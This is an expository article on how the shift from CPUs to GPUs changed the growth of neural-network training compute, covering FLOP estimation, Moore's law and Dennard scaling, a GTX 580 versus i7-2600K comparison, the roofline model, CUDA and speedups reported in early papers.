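# How the move from CPUs to GPUs changed the growth of compute for training neural networks

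## How training compute is counted, and what Moore's law predicts

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic a computer performs while fitting a neural network to data. Researchers use it to compare the scale of machine-learning systems, including systems built decades apart. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a survey of more than 120 systems by the research group Epoch AI, found that the training compute of notable models doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010 and about every six months after that. Around the time of the change, researchers moved training from CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, to GPUs, which were first made for graphics and do many similar calculations at once. To judge how much of the faster growth came from that move, we need to know what the compute figures count and how fast chips were already improving.

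### Counting the arithmetic

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the computer runs an example, such as a photograph, through the layers and measures the error, the difference between the output and the right answer. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. In the weight update, it shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Programs usually run a batch of examples through both passes before each update.

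Almost all of this is multiplication and addition of numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. One such operation is a FLOP. A layer with N inputs and M outputs has N × M weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2 × N × M FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice that. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, the computer must find out at each layer how the error depends on the weights and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass did. The weight update adds little, since one update serves a whole batch. This gives a simple rule:

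training compute ≈ 3 × FLOP per forward pass × number of examples × number of passes through the data

If a network uses each weight once per example, the rule becomes 6 × weights × examples × passes. Image networks often apply the same weights at many positions in the picture, so for those networks the formula uses the number of connections instead of the number of weights.

The rule doesn't depend on the machine, so it can be used across seven decades of hardware. It also doesn't account for precision. Under the current rules of Epoch AI's database, set out in *Estimation*, an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the shorter numbers carry less information and take fewer resources to process. Some of the growth in FLOP since 2012 therefore consists of operations on shorter numbers.

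### Four factors

The second way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware. It needs a measure of speed, FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a chip performs per second. (FLOP is an amount and FLOP/s is a rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour.)

training compute = number of chips × peak throughput per chip × utilisation × time

Peak throughput is the chip's maximum FLOP/s according to its specification. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some parts of the work do not spread evenly over the chip's circuits. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs on many chips. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis that used both estimation methods, assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on the experience of OpenAI's staff.

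The two methods give similar totals for the image-recognition network VGG. Its developers trained it with 74 passes through 1.2 million images, at 16 billion multiply-add pairs per image in the forward pass. Counting two operations per pair, and multiplying by three to cover both the forward and backward passes, gives 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The hardware method uses four GPUs, each with a peak of 5.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s, running for 15 days at 33% utilisation. This gives about 8.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which OpenAI rounds up to 10¹⁹. The agreement is closer than one should expect in general. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three for models after 2012 and within a factor of ten for older ones, whose papers often left out details of the machines used. At a doubling time of 20 months, a factor of ten is five and a half years of growth, so estimation error alone can put a single early model years off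 the trend, and a usable growth rate requires a long run of models.

Since the four factors multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too. If developers use twice as many chips as the year before, and each chip is 1.4 times as fast, compute rises 2.8-fold with the other two factors unchanged. Some factors can grow more than others. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a developer who starts at 33% can at most triple compute by raising it. The number of chips is limited only by how many somebody will pay for.

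### Compute available and compute used

Datasets of training compute record what developers used, which can differ greatly from what they could have used with the chips that existed and that they could afford. OpenAI measured compute per model rather than the speed of one GPU or the size of the largest data centre, and noted that limits on splitting up the work had kept the compute used for single models far below total compute. GPUs, for example, were on sale for years before 2012, but few machine-learning researchers trained models on them.

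Compute used can therefore grow without any progress in hardware. A laboratory that trains each model on one of its hundred chips can raise its compute per model a hundredfold by learning to use them all together. OpenAI found that compute used had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. It attributed this to both how much compute was possible and how much people were willing to spend, but could not separate the two with its data.

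Epoch AI counted only the final training run of each model, because researchers seldom report how much compute they used for experiments and failed attempts. Its data therefore can't show whether the share of compute going into experiments changed over the years.

### Growth rates and one-time gains

A quantity that doubles every m months grows each year by the factor

g = 2^(12/m)

Small differences in doubling time become very large over a decade.

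| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41× | 32× |
| 20 months | 1.5× | 64× |
| 6 months | 4× | about 1,000,000× |

A new kind of chip can raise the level of compute once without changing its later growth rate, or it can change the growth rate. Suppose compute has been growing 1.5-fold a year. In the first line below, a better chip brings a one-time tenfold gain in year 1 and the old growth continues. In the second, there is no jump, but growth rises to fourfold a year.

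| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time tenfold gain | 1 | 15 | 23 | 34 | 51 | 76 |
| Faster growth | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |

The line with the one-time gain is above the line with faster growth for two years and below it from the third. By year 5, the old trend would have reached 7.6 times its starting level. The line with the one-time gain stays at ten times the old trend, while the line with faster growth has reached 135 times the old trend and that ratio is still rising.

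Real data are harder to interpret, because people adopt a new chip gradually. If the same tenfold gain is spread evenly over five years, it multiplies each year's growth factor by about 1.6. Compute then grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling in under ten months, and those five years alone would look like a faster trend. Only later data can show whether growth falls back to 1.5-fold a year, as it would after a one-time gain, or stays higher.

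### Moore's law

The usual benchmark for the speed of progress in chips is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors per unit of chip area doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches from which chips are built. The original observation, which Gordon Moore made in a magazine article while research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, was partly about cost. Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper until manufacturing defects outweigh the saving, so at any time there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at 50, noted that it had been doubling every year, and projected 65,000 for 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years after 1980 (Ghose, 2024, *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures*).

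Neither version is about speed. Moore did remark that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area, but he gave no rate. Many people, however, use "Moore's law" to mean that performance should double every two years. Merritt describes it this way in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article for the GPU maker Nvidia.

Moore's law predicts the growth of training compute only under some added assumptions. If a chip's throughput rises in proportion to its transistor count, chips stay the same size, and researchers keep the number of chips, their utilisation and the length of training runs constant, then training compute doubles every 24 months. The measured doubling time before 2010 was slightly shorter, at 20 months. Over a decade this gives twice as much growth, a difference well within the uncertainty of the early estimates. Under these assumptions, growth in that period can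 fairly be described as in line with Moore's law.

Transistor density has recently fallen behind the Moore's law trend. *the pace of progress 4 years later*, a review of chip data written after TSMC's 3-nanometre process of 2023, found the densest chips only about 35% denser than the best of 2021. The review also notes that density had often lagged the trend by nearly as much just before a new generation arrived. The trend in cost looks worse. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that the price of a given area of processed silicon now rises faster than transistor density.

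### How density became speed, and why it stopped

For about three decades, more transistors did mean faster processors because of a second regularity, Dennard scaling. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ and cut its voltage by the same factor. They built transistors at two sizes, with κ = 5, and found that the small ones behaved electrically like the large ones once they rescaled the axes of their plots.

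The power a circuit uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (roughly, the charge it must move per volt), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. Shrinking the circuit by a factor of κ divides C by κ and V² by κ², and lets it switch κ times as fast. Power per circuit therefore falls by a factor of κ². Its area falls by the same factor, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. One generation of manufacturing typically meant κ = 1.4, which put twice as many transistors on the same area and let each switch 40% faster, with no increase in total power.

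CPU designers raised clock speeds even faster by having the chip do less work in each clock cycle, and they used the extra transistors for circuits that find instructions a single program can execute at the same time. Both methods used a lot of power. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), if Intel's Pentium 4 and its older i486 were made with the same manufacturing technology, the Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast and use 23 times the power.

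Dennard scaling ended because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is supposed to be off. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, which designers had to lower along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. Lowering the threshold increases leakage about tenfold for every 100 millivolts, according to the National Research Council. Dennard and colleagues had pointed out in 1974 that this one property does not scale, but early thresholds of around 800 millivolts were high enough that leakage was not a concern. By the 90-nanometre generation of the mid-2000s, leakage was a noticeable part of a chip's total power, and designers nearly stopped lowering voltages.

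With V fixed, raising the clock by 40% in each generation doubles the heat per square millimetre, and even keeping the clock unchanged raises it by 40%. Desktop processors were already near 130 watts, about the most that air cooling can remove, and clock speeds levelled off around 2004. Single-processor performance, which the National Research Council approximated by clock rate, had been growing about 100-fold per decade, and the council forecast growth of about twofold per decade after 2004. The number of transistors per chip kept rising at the old pace.

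Manufacturers then used the additional transistors to put several simpler processors, called cores, on one chip. A simpler core spends less energy on each instruction, so several of them can do more work in total within the same power limit. The gain depends on how much of a program can run in parallel. If a fraction f can, and n cores share it, Amdahl's law gives the speedup as

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

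With f = 0.4, the speedup stays below 1.7 however many cores the chip has. With f = 0.99, 32 cores give a speedup of about 24. Power also remained a limit. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* modelled chips with a few large cores and chips with many small ones, all running highly parallel programs, and projected a 3.7- to 7.9-fold gain over the ten years from 2008. Those gains correspond to doubling times of about five years and a little over three years, both longer than under Moore's law.

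Most software of the time was written as one sequence of instructions and gained little from extra cores. Neural networks could gain more because the multiplications within a layer do not depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands of them at once.

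## Why a GPU does more neural-network arithmetic than a CPU

Programmers can write almost all the arithmetic of training as multiplications of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). A large matrix multiplication consists of many independent sums and needs little data from memory relative to the amount of arithmetic. GPUs are much faster than CPUs at this work, partly because more of the chip does arithmetic and partly because the chips are larger and have faster memory.

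### Training as matrix multiplication

To multiply two matrices, a computer pairs every row of the first with every column of the second. For each pair, it multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products to get one entry of the result.

Take a layer with N inputs and M outputs, and a batch of b examples. The weights form a matrix W with M rows and N columns. The inputs form a matrix X with N rows and b columns, one column per example. The forward pass is then a single multiplication:

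Y = W X

Each column of Y holds the layer's M outputs for one example. The backward pass starts from a matrix G of the same shape as Y, whose entries give the change in the error for a small change in each output. The computer calculates two products from it (ᵀ means that rows and columns have changed places):

effect of the inputs on the error = Wᵀ G

effect of the weights on the error = G Xᵀ

Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications. The forward pass computes WX, where W is the layer's M × N weight matrix and X contains the inputs for a batch of b examples. The backward pass uses G, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, to compute WᵀG for the preceding layer's backward pass and GXᵀ for the weight update. Each multiplication takes about 2 × M × N × b operations, which gives the six operations per weight and example in the rule for training compute.

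A few steps are not matrix multiplications. Between layers, a network applies a simple function to each output, such as setting negative values to zero. That takes one or two operations per number, while each entry of Y takes 2 × N, or 8,000 in a layer with 4,000 inputs. In image networks that apply the same weights at many positions, programmers can turn the layer into a matrix multiplication by copying patches of the picture into the columns of X. Similarly, in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) wrote the updates for deep belief networks, a type of network popular at the time, as matrix operations on whole batches so that a GPU could run them.

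### Operations per byte

A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers it has received from memory, and fetching them often takes longer than the arithmetic. How much this slows a program depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte moved to or from memory.

Multiplying two n × n matrices gives n² entries, each of which takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the total is 2n³ operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which makes 3n² numbers. In the 32-bit format FP32 a number takes up 4 bytes, so

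arithmetic intensity = 2n³ / (4 × 3n²) = n/6 FLOP per byte

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 10 FLOP per byte of data at n = 60 and 1,000 at n = 6,000. Doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four, because each number in the two input matrices is used in n multiplications.

Batch size has a similar effect. For the forward pass of a layer, the same calculation gives

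arithmetic intensity = M × N × b / (2 × (M × N + N × b + M × b))

For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the results are:

| Batch size | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 333 |

When the chip processes one example at a time, it reads each 4-byte weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. When it processes 100 examples together, it does 200 operations for the same read. The gain tapers off once the inputs and outputs account for as much memory traffic as the weights.

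These figures assume that the chip moves each number only once, which would require it to hold whole matrices. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix takes up 64 MB, more than the on-chip memory of the time, so programs calculate the result in square tiles. For a tile of t × t entries, the chip reads t rows of one matrix and t columns of the other, or 2tn numbers, and does 2t²n operations. This gives t/4 FLOP per byte, or 16 for a 64 × 64 tile. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, a comparison by Intel engineers (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010), concludes that arithmetic, not memory, limits matrix multiplication when the tiles are suitable.

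### Where the transistors go

CPU designers aim to finish a single sequence of instructions quickly, and much of the delay in such a sequence comes from waiting. Data from main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles to arrive, so caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip, keep copies of recently used data to handle most requests. Programs also contain branches, where the next instruction depends on a result that is not ready yet. A branch predictor uses the program's past behaviour to select the likelier path, and the processor starts on that path, discarding the work if the prediction was wrong. Out-of-order circuits find later instructions whose inputs are ready and run them while earlier ones wait.

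A CPU's caches and control circuits take up much of the chip. The Core i7-2600K, an Intel desktop CPU from early 2011, has four cores and a shared 8 MB cache. At the usual six transistors per bit, that cache alone needs about 400 million transistors, over a third of the chip's total. *2nd Generation Intel Core Processor Family*, a talk by Lempel, one of the design's managers, describes each core as also having a branch predictor, a store of decoded instructions, an out-of-order scheduler and its own caches. Each core's arithmetic units can start eight 32-bit multiplications and eight additions per clock cycle.

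In graphics, as Lee and colleagues explain, a processor can calculate each pixel separately, and a delay to one pixel does no harm as long as the whole picture is ready in time. GPU designers could therefore accept slow individual threads (sequences of instructions) in return for running a great many of them.

In Nvidia's GTX 280, a GPU released in 2008, eight arithmetic units share one circuit that fetches instructions. Over four clock cycles, the eight units apply each instruction to a group of 32 threads, which Nvidia calls a warp. Each thread uses its own data, so the chip fetches and decodes an instruction once for 32 calculations. The eight units and their shared circuit are part of a multiprocessor, which is small enough that Nvidia could put 30 of them on the chip.

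The GTX 280 has tiny caches, so it copes with slow memory mainly by switching to other threads. Each multiprocessor can hold 32 warps (groups of 32 threads), for a total of 30,720 threads on the chip. If data takes 400 cycles to arrive and each warp has 20 cycles of work between requests, 20 other warps can keep the arithmetic units busy while one waits. The units can therefore stay busy even though each thread spends most of its time waiting.

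GPUs also have wide connections to their memory. The GTX 580, released in 2010, moves 384 bits at a time, about 4 billion times a second, for 192 GB/s. The CPU i7-2600K moves 128 bits at a time, 1.33 billion times a second, for 21 GB/s. A GPU only gets near its full bandwidth when neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, because the hardware can then combine their requests. Matrices suit this well because programs store their entries in order.

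Because of this design, fewer kinds of program run well on a GPU. If the threads of a warp take different sides of a branch, the hardware has to run both sides in turn, leaving some threads idle each time. Raina and colleagues saw the main challenge as redesigning the learning algorithm to fit such constraints.

### The energy cost of an instruction

The power limit that stopped clock speeds from rising in the mid-2000s also makes shared instructions valuable. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, compares the energy used by a whole instruction with the energy used by its arithmetic. An instruction on the ARM A-15, an out-of-order CPU, uses about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A 16-bit integer addition in the same 28-nanometre technology uses 0.032 picojoules, about 1/7,800 as much. Nearly all the rest goes to handling the instruction and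 its data.

Integer addition is an extreme case because it uses less energy than almost any other processor operation. Training in the early 2010s mostly used 32-bit floating-point (FP32) numbers. By Dally's figures for 45-nanometre chips, an FP32 multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules and an addition uses 0.9. Together they use 4.6 picojoules, still only about a fiftieth of the energy of the CPU instruction. CPUs also have vector instructions, which spread the overhead by applying one operation to several numbers at once. In the i7-2600K, they handle eight FP32 numbers at a time.

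GPUs also spend energy on overhead, even though the threads in a warp share instructions. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules for an instruction whose 16-bit multiplication and addition use 1.5 picojoules. Nvidia later reduced the overhead further with matrix units.

Reading memory can take even more energy. Reading a 32-bit number from main memory uses 640 picojoules, compared with 5 from a small memory on the chip. A chip has to use each number from main memory in about 140 multiply-add pairs before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the reading. Multiplying two n × n matrices involves n/3 such pairs for each number moved, so it reaches that point when n is about 400.

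### Two chips of the same winter

The best way to separate the effect of design from that of transistor density is to compare a CPU and a GPU released at about the same time. Nvidia released the GTX 580 GPU in November 2010, and Intel released the i7-2600K CPU in January 2011. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network usually credited with starting the move to GPUs, was trained on the GTX 580.

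Peak throughput follows from the number of arithmetic units and the clock speed. According to Nvidia's white paper on Fermi, the design behind the GTX 580, such a chip has 512 units that can each do one multiplication and one addition per cycle. At 1.544 GHz that makes

512 × 2 × 1.544 billion = 1,581 GFLOP/s

where 1 GFLOP/s is a billion operations per second. The i7-2600K has four cores, each doing 16 operations per cycle at 3.4 GHz:

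4 × 16 × 3.4 billion = 218 GFLOP/s

An export-compliance sheet from Intel (2012) lists half as much, 108.8 GFLOP/s. That matches the rate for 64-bit arithmetic, in which the same circuits process half as many numbers at a time.

The power ratings below come from TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580* and *Intel Core i7-2600K*. The chip areas come from TechPowerUp's *MSI GTX 580 OC* and Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Second-Gen Core CPUs*. The CPU's bandwidth is Intel's figure for the i7-2600, a closely related model.

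| | i7-2600K | GTX 580 | GPU ÷ CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput, FP32 | 218 GFLOP/s | 1,581 GFLOP/s | 7.3 |
| Transistors | 1.16 billion | 3.0 billion | 2.6 |
| Manufacturing process | 32 nm | 40 nm | |
| Chip area | 216 mm² | 520 mm² | 2.4 |
| Transistors per mm² | 5.4 million | 5.8 million | 1.07 |
| Memory bandwidth | 21 GB/s | 192 GB/s | 9.2 |
| Power | 95 W | 244 W | 2.6 |
| FLOP/s per transistor | 188 | 527 | 2.8 |

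The GPU does 7.3 times as many operations per second as the CPU, mainly because its chip is 2.4 times as large and each transistor contributes 2.8 times as many operations per second. Transistor density explains almost none of the difference, since the GPU was made with an older manufacturing process and has only about 7% more transistors per square millimetre. In multiplicative terms, about half of the lead comes from a design that gets more operations from each transistor, and most of the rest comes from the larger chip.

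The GPU's 2.8-fold lead per transistor depends on how the transistors are counted. Shimpi (2011) explains in *Counting Transistors* that Intel quoted two totals for this CPU, 995 million in the circuit diagram and 1.16 billion on the manufactured chip, because engineers sometimes lay out one transistor in the diagram as several on the chip. Nvidia gives 3.0 billion for the GPU without saying which way it counted. With the lower CPU total, the GPU's lead falls to 2.4-fold.

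A larger problem is that the i7-2600K's transistor count includes a small graphics processor and other circuits that add nothing to its 218 GFLOP/s. Tom's Hardware gives 995 million transistors for this quad-core chip and 624 million for a dual-core version with the same graphics. The difference of about 370 million is for two cores and their share of the cache, so four cores account for about 740 million. If we count only those 740 million for the CPU but every transistor for the GPU, including those in circuits used only for graphics, the GPU still does 1.8 times as many operations per transistor. The gain from design was therefore between 1.8- and 2.8-fold for this pair of chips.

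The GPU's lead per watt is also 2.8-fold. This probably understates it, because the GPU's 244 watts cover the whole card, including memory, while the CPU's 95 watts cover only the processor.

For a laboratory that moves its training from one chip to the other, the 7.3-fold increase in peak throughput is a one-time gain.

### The roofline model

Peak throughput is a poor guide to the speed of a program that spends most of its time waiting for memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple upper limit that takes both into account:

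attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line and then turns flat, like the edge of a roof. The two parts meet at the ridge point, the lowest intensity at which a program can reach peak throughput. (Williams and colleagues call the quantity operational intensity, because they count only traffic to main memory and exclude traffic between the processor and its caches. Arithmetic intensity as used here means the same thing.)

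Adding arithmetic throughput without adding memory bandwidth raises the ridge point. AMD's Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak throughput of the older X2 but used the same memory connection, so the ridge point rose from 1 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. Programs with an intensity below 1 FLOP per byte gained nothing.

The ridge point is 1,581 / 192, or about 8 FLOP per byte, for the GTX 580 and about 10 for the i7-2600K. The table applies the model to training steps in a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs. In the simplest weight update, the chip reads a weight and its calculated effect on the error, does two operations and writes the new weight, moving 12 bytes in total.

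| Step | FLOP per byte | i7-2600K, GFLOP/s | GTX 580, GFLOP/s | GPU ÷ CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update | 0.17 | 3.5 | 32 | 9.2 |
| Forward pass, batch of 1 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 96 | 9.2 |
| Forward pass, batch of 10 | 5 | 105 | 958 | 9.2 |
| Forward pass, batch of 100 | 48 | 218 | 1,581 | 7.3 |

Every step runs faster on the GPU. The steps in the first three rows gain from its higher memory bandwidth, and the GPU would have no lead on them if it had the CPU's memory. Only the step in the last row makes full use of the arithmetic units. With a batch of 1, the GTX 580 can reach only 6% of its peak arithmetic rate.

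These are upper limits, and for small layers the CPU can do better than the table suggests, because its cache may hold all the weights. Measurements by Lee and colleagues on an older pair of chips are consistent with this. Their GPU had 4.7 times the bandwidth of their CPU and was 5 and 5.3 times as fast on two programs that do little arithmetic on large amounts of data. It was only 1.9 times as fast on a program that multiplies sparse matrices, where much of the data fitted in the CPU's cache.

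### CUDA

GPUs had this kind of hardware advantage before most researchers could use it. Nvidia's white paper dates efforts to run non-graphics work on GPUs to 2003. At that time, programmers had to use graphics software and express their problem in terms of corner points, textures (images that a GPU stretches over surfaces) and shaders (small programs that calculate the colour of each pixel). To multiply two matrices, a programmer might store them as images and have the GPU draw the product. These programs could not read and write memory at arbitrary addresses, which ruled out many algorithms and made others awkward.

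Nvidia's GeForce 8800, released in November 2006, replaced separate processors for corner points and pixels with a single type that could run general programs. Threads could exchange data through a small on-chip memory. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, let programmers write for this hardware in the common language C with a few extensions.

In CUDA, a programmer writes a function, called a kernel, for a single thread and specifies how many threads should run it. In a matrix multiplication, each thread can use its index to find the row and column of one entry of the result and calculate that entry, so a 1,000 × 1,000 product uses a million threads. The hardware assigns threads to multiprocessors in blocks. The threads in a block can load a tile of each matrix into shared on-chip memory, where all of them can use it, and this gives the program the high arithmetic intensity calculated above.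 A tile of 16 × 16 entries gives 4 FLOP per byte, which is below the GTX 580's ridge point of 8. Having each thread calculate several entries allows a larger tile, which raises the intensity.

Many researchers did not have to write such kernels themselves. Raina and colleagues, for example, used the manufacturer's linear algebra software for the matrix operations and wrote code for the simpler steps in between.

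CUDA reduced the time and specialist knowledge needed to use a GPU. Because it did not raise any chip's peak throughput, it affected how much compute researchers used more than how much was available to them.

### Where the advantage shrinks

Amdahl's law limits the gain from a GPU just as it limits the gain from extra CPU cores, except that n is now the speedup of the parallel part. Suppose that in part of a training run, a CPU spends 90 seconds on matrix multiplication and 10 seconds preparing images one after another. If a GPU does the multiplications 7.3 times as fast, they take 12.3 seconds. The total falls from 100 seconds to 22.3, so the whole program runs 4.5 times as fast. Image preparation now takes 45% of the time, and even an infinitely fast GPU could not raise the speedup above 10.

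Frequent coordination between threads has a similar effect. One program that Lee and colleagues tested, a physics solver from computer games, has to finish each of many small batches before starting the next. The CPU had to start every batch on the GPU, and the program ran 1.9 times slower this way than on the CPU alone.

Small batches leave the GPU short of data, as the roofline model shows, and can also leave it short of threads. With one thread per output, a layer with 4,000 outputs and a batch of 1 provides 4,000 threads, while a chip like the GTX 280 can hold 30,720. Researchers cannot make batches arbitrarily large, because larger batches mean fewer weight updates per pass through the data. Raina and colleagues used batches of 192, which would put the 4,000 × 4,000 layer at 88 FLOP per byte, well above the ridge point. Their speedup was smaller for a network that divided the image into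 patches, each with its own weights, because the GPU had to multiply many small matrices.

A graphics card's memory limits the size of the network it can train. The GTX 580 has 1.5 GB, while a computer with an i7-2600 can have 32 GB. Each weight takes 4 bytes and its gradient takes another 4, so the GTX 580 has room for at most 200 million weights. In practice it holds fewer, because it must also store every layer's inputs for the whole batch for use in the backward pass.

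Data also has to reach the card from the computer's main memory, over a connection much slower than the card's own memory. Raina and colleagues reported that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices on their GTX 280 took about 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5% spent on the calculation and the rest on transfers. The 0.5% figure cannot be right, because it would mean 2 billion operations in 0.1 milliseconds, or 20,000 GFLOP/s, over 20 times the card's peak. GPU programs often start a calculation and carry on before it has finished, so the timer may have counted most of the calculation as part of the next transfer. At the 364 GFLOP/s that Lee and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication on the same model, the calculation would take 5.5 milliseconds, a little over a quarter of the total, so transfers would still have taken most of the time.

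Training can avoid most of these transfers because it reuses the same weights. Raina and colleagues kept the weights in the card's memory throughout training and sent over the examples in large chunks. For the layer with 4,000 inputs and outputs, a batch of 192 examples is 3 MB. The GTX 580's connection to the computer carries at most 8 GB/s in each direction, so sending the batch takes about 0.4 milliseconds, while the forward and backward passes take at least 12 milliseconds. Sending the 64 MB of weights with every batch would add 8 milliseconds each way.

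## How much faster GPUs were in practice, 2004 to 2013

Between 2004 and 2010, researchers who moved neural networks to GPUs reported speedups from about 3-fold to more than 100-fold. The GTX 580 GPU had only about a seven- to ninefold advantage over the i7-2600K CPU, so hardware alone cannot explain the largest reported speedups. In most of those cases, the CPU program used for comparison was also slow.

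### Before CUDA

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro to run, but not train, a small network that finds text in pictures. The network examines an 11 × 11 window around each pixel and has 30 units in each hidden layer (a layer between input and output). Oh and Jung combined many windows into one matrix and multiplied it by the network's weights on the card. The GPU took 0.53 seconds and the CPU 11.7 seconds, making the GPU about 22 times as fast, which they rounded to 20. Nearly 90% of the GPU's time was spent converting the data into textures, so the arithmetic alone ran about 190 times as fast as the CPU's whole calculation. That suggests the CPU code was very slow, but Oh and Jung described neither the CPU nor its program.

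In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) trained a neural network on a GPU. They wanted to shorten training, which could take three weeks or more for a handwriting recogniser. Their test network had one hidden layer and learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. They compared Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra with a 3 GHz Pentium 4, which ran either their own basic code or MKL, Intel's library of tuned mathematical routines. The speedups below are relative to the basic code.

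| Hidden units | Basic CPU code, images per second | MKL speedup | GPU speedup | GPU ÷ MKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 600 | 165 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

On the largest network, the GPU was 3.3 times as fast as the basic code but only 1.5 times as fast as MKL. On the smallest network, MKL was faster than the GPU. An ATI card trained the largest network seven times as fast as the basic code, but it calculated with 24-bit numbers. Training adds many tiny changes to each weight, and rounding to 24 bits lost enough of them to double the network's error rate. Steinkraus and colleagues expected the GPU's lead to grow because GPUs were improving faster than CPUs. The latest generation of cards had already doubled the speed of their program.

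Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, got similar results with convolutional networks, which reuse a small set of weights, called a filter, across an image. They rewrote each layer as a matrix multiplication and used a tuned CPU library, which made their character-recognition networks 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast. Their GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original program, but only about 1.3 times as fast as the improved CPU version. Few researchers would have wanted to learn shader programming for a gain of that size.

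### The first results with CUDA

Reported speedups rose sharply once researchers had CUDA and GPUs that supported it. Raina and colleagues trained single layers of deep belief networks on a GTX 280 and on a 3.16 GHz dual-core CPU. For the CPU they used Goto BLAS, the faster of two tuned matrix libraries they tried. The times below are for one million examples and include transfers to and from the GPU.

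| Inputs × outputs | Weights | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 36.9 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

The first two speedups are roughly what the hardware allows. The GTX 280's 240 arithmetic units have a peak of about 620 GFLOP/s if each does one multiplication and one addition per cycle. Intel's desktop CPUs of the time could do eight operations per cycle in each core, so a dual-core chip at 3.16 GHz had a peak of 51 GFLOP/s, about a twelfth as much.

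The last two speedups are much larger than that ratio. The timings from Raina and colleagues suggest that this is mostly because the CPU slowed down. Between the second network and the fourth, the CPU's time per weight almost quadrupled, while the GPU's fell by 13%. If the CPU had kept its speed from the second network, the GPU would have been about 19 times as fast as the CPU on the fourth. Raina and colleagues instead credited the GPU, which can hide memory delays better when the matrices are large.

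Two versions of the paper's abstract give different maximum speedups. Raina and colleagues report up to 70 times the speed of the dual-core CPU in the conference paper, which matches the table, but up to 55 times in the other version. Neither version explains the difference. The reported speedup for sparse coding, the other learning method in the paper, is also 5- to 15-fold in the conference paper but 5- to 16-fold in the other version. The version with 55 most likely uses earlier measurements.

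Krizhevsky (2009), who later built AlexNet, reported even larger gains in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*. His GPU code ran the convolutions of a small image network 125 to 150 times as fast as a 2.4 GHz Core 2 Duo. His timings imply that the CPU code reached only about 5% of the processor's peak speed. One step applies 64 filters to 128 images at 1,024 positions each, with 192 multiply-add pairs per position, for a total of 3.2 billion operations. The GPU took 13 milliseconds, or about 244 GFLOP/s. The CPU took 125 times as long, so it ran at about 2 GFLOP/s, compared with a peak of 38 GFLOP/s. If the CPU code had reached half that peak, the GPU would have been about 13 times as fast.

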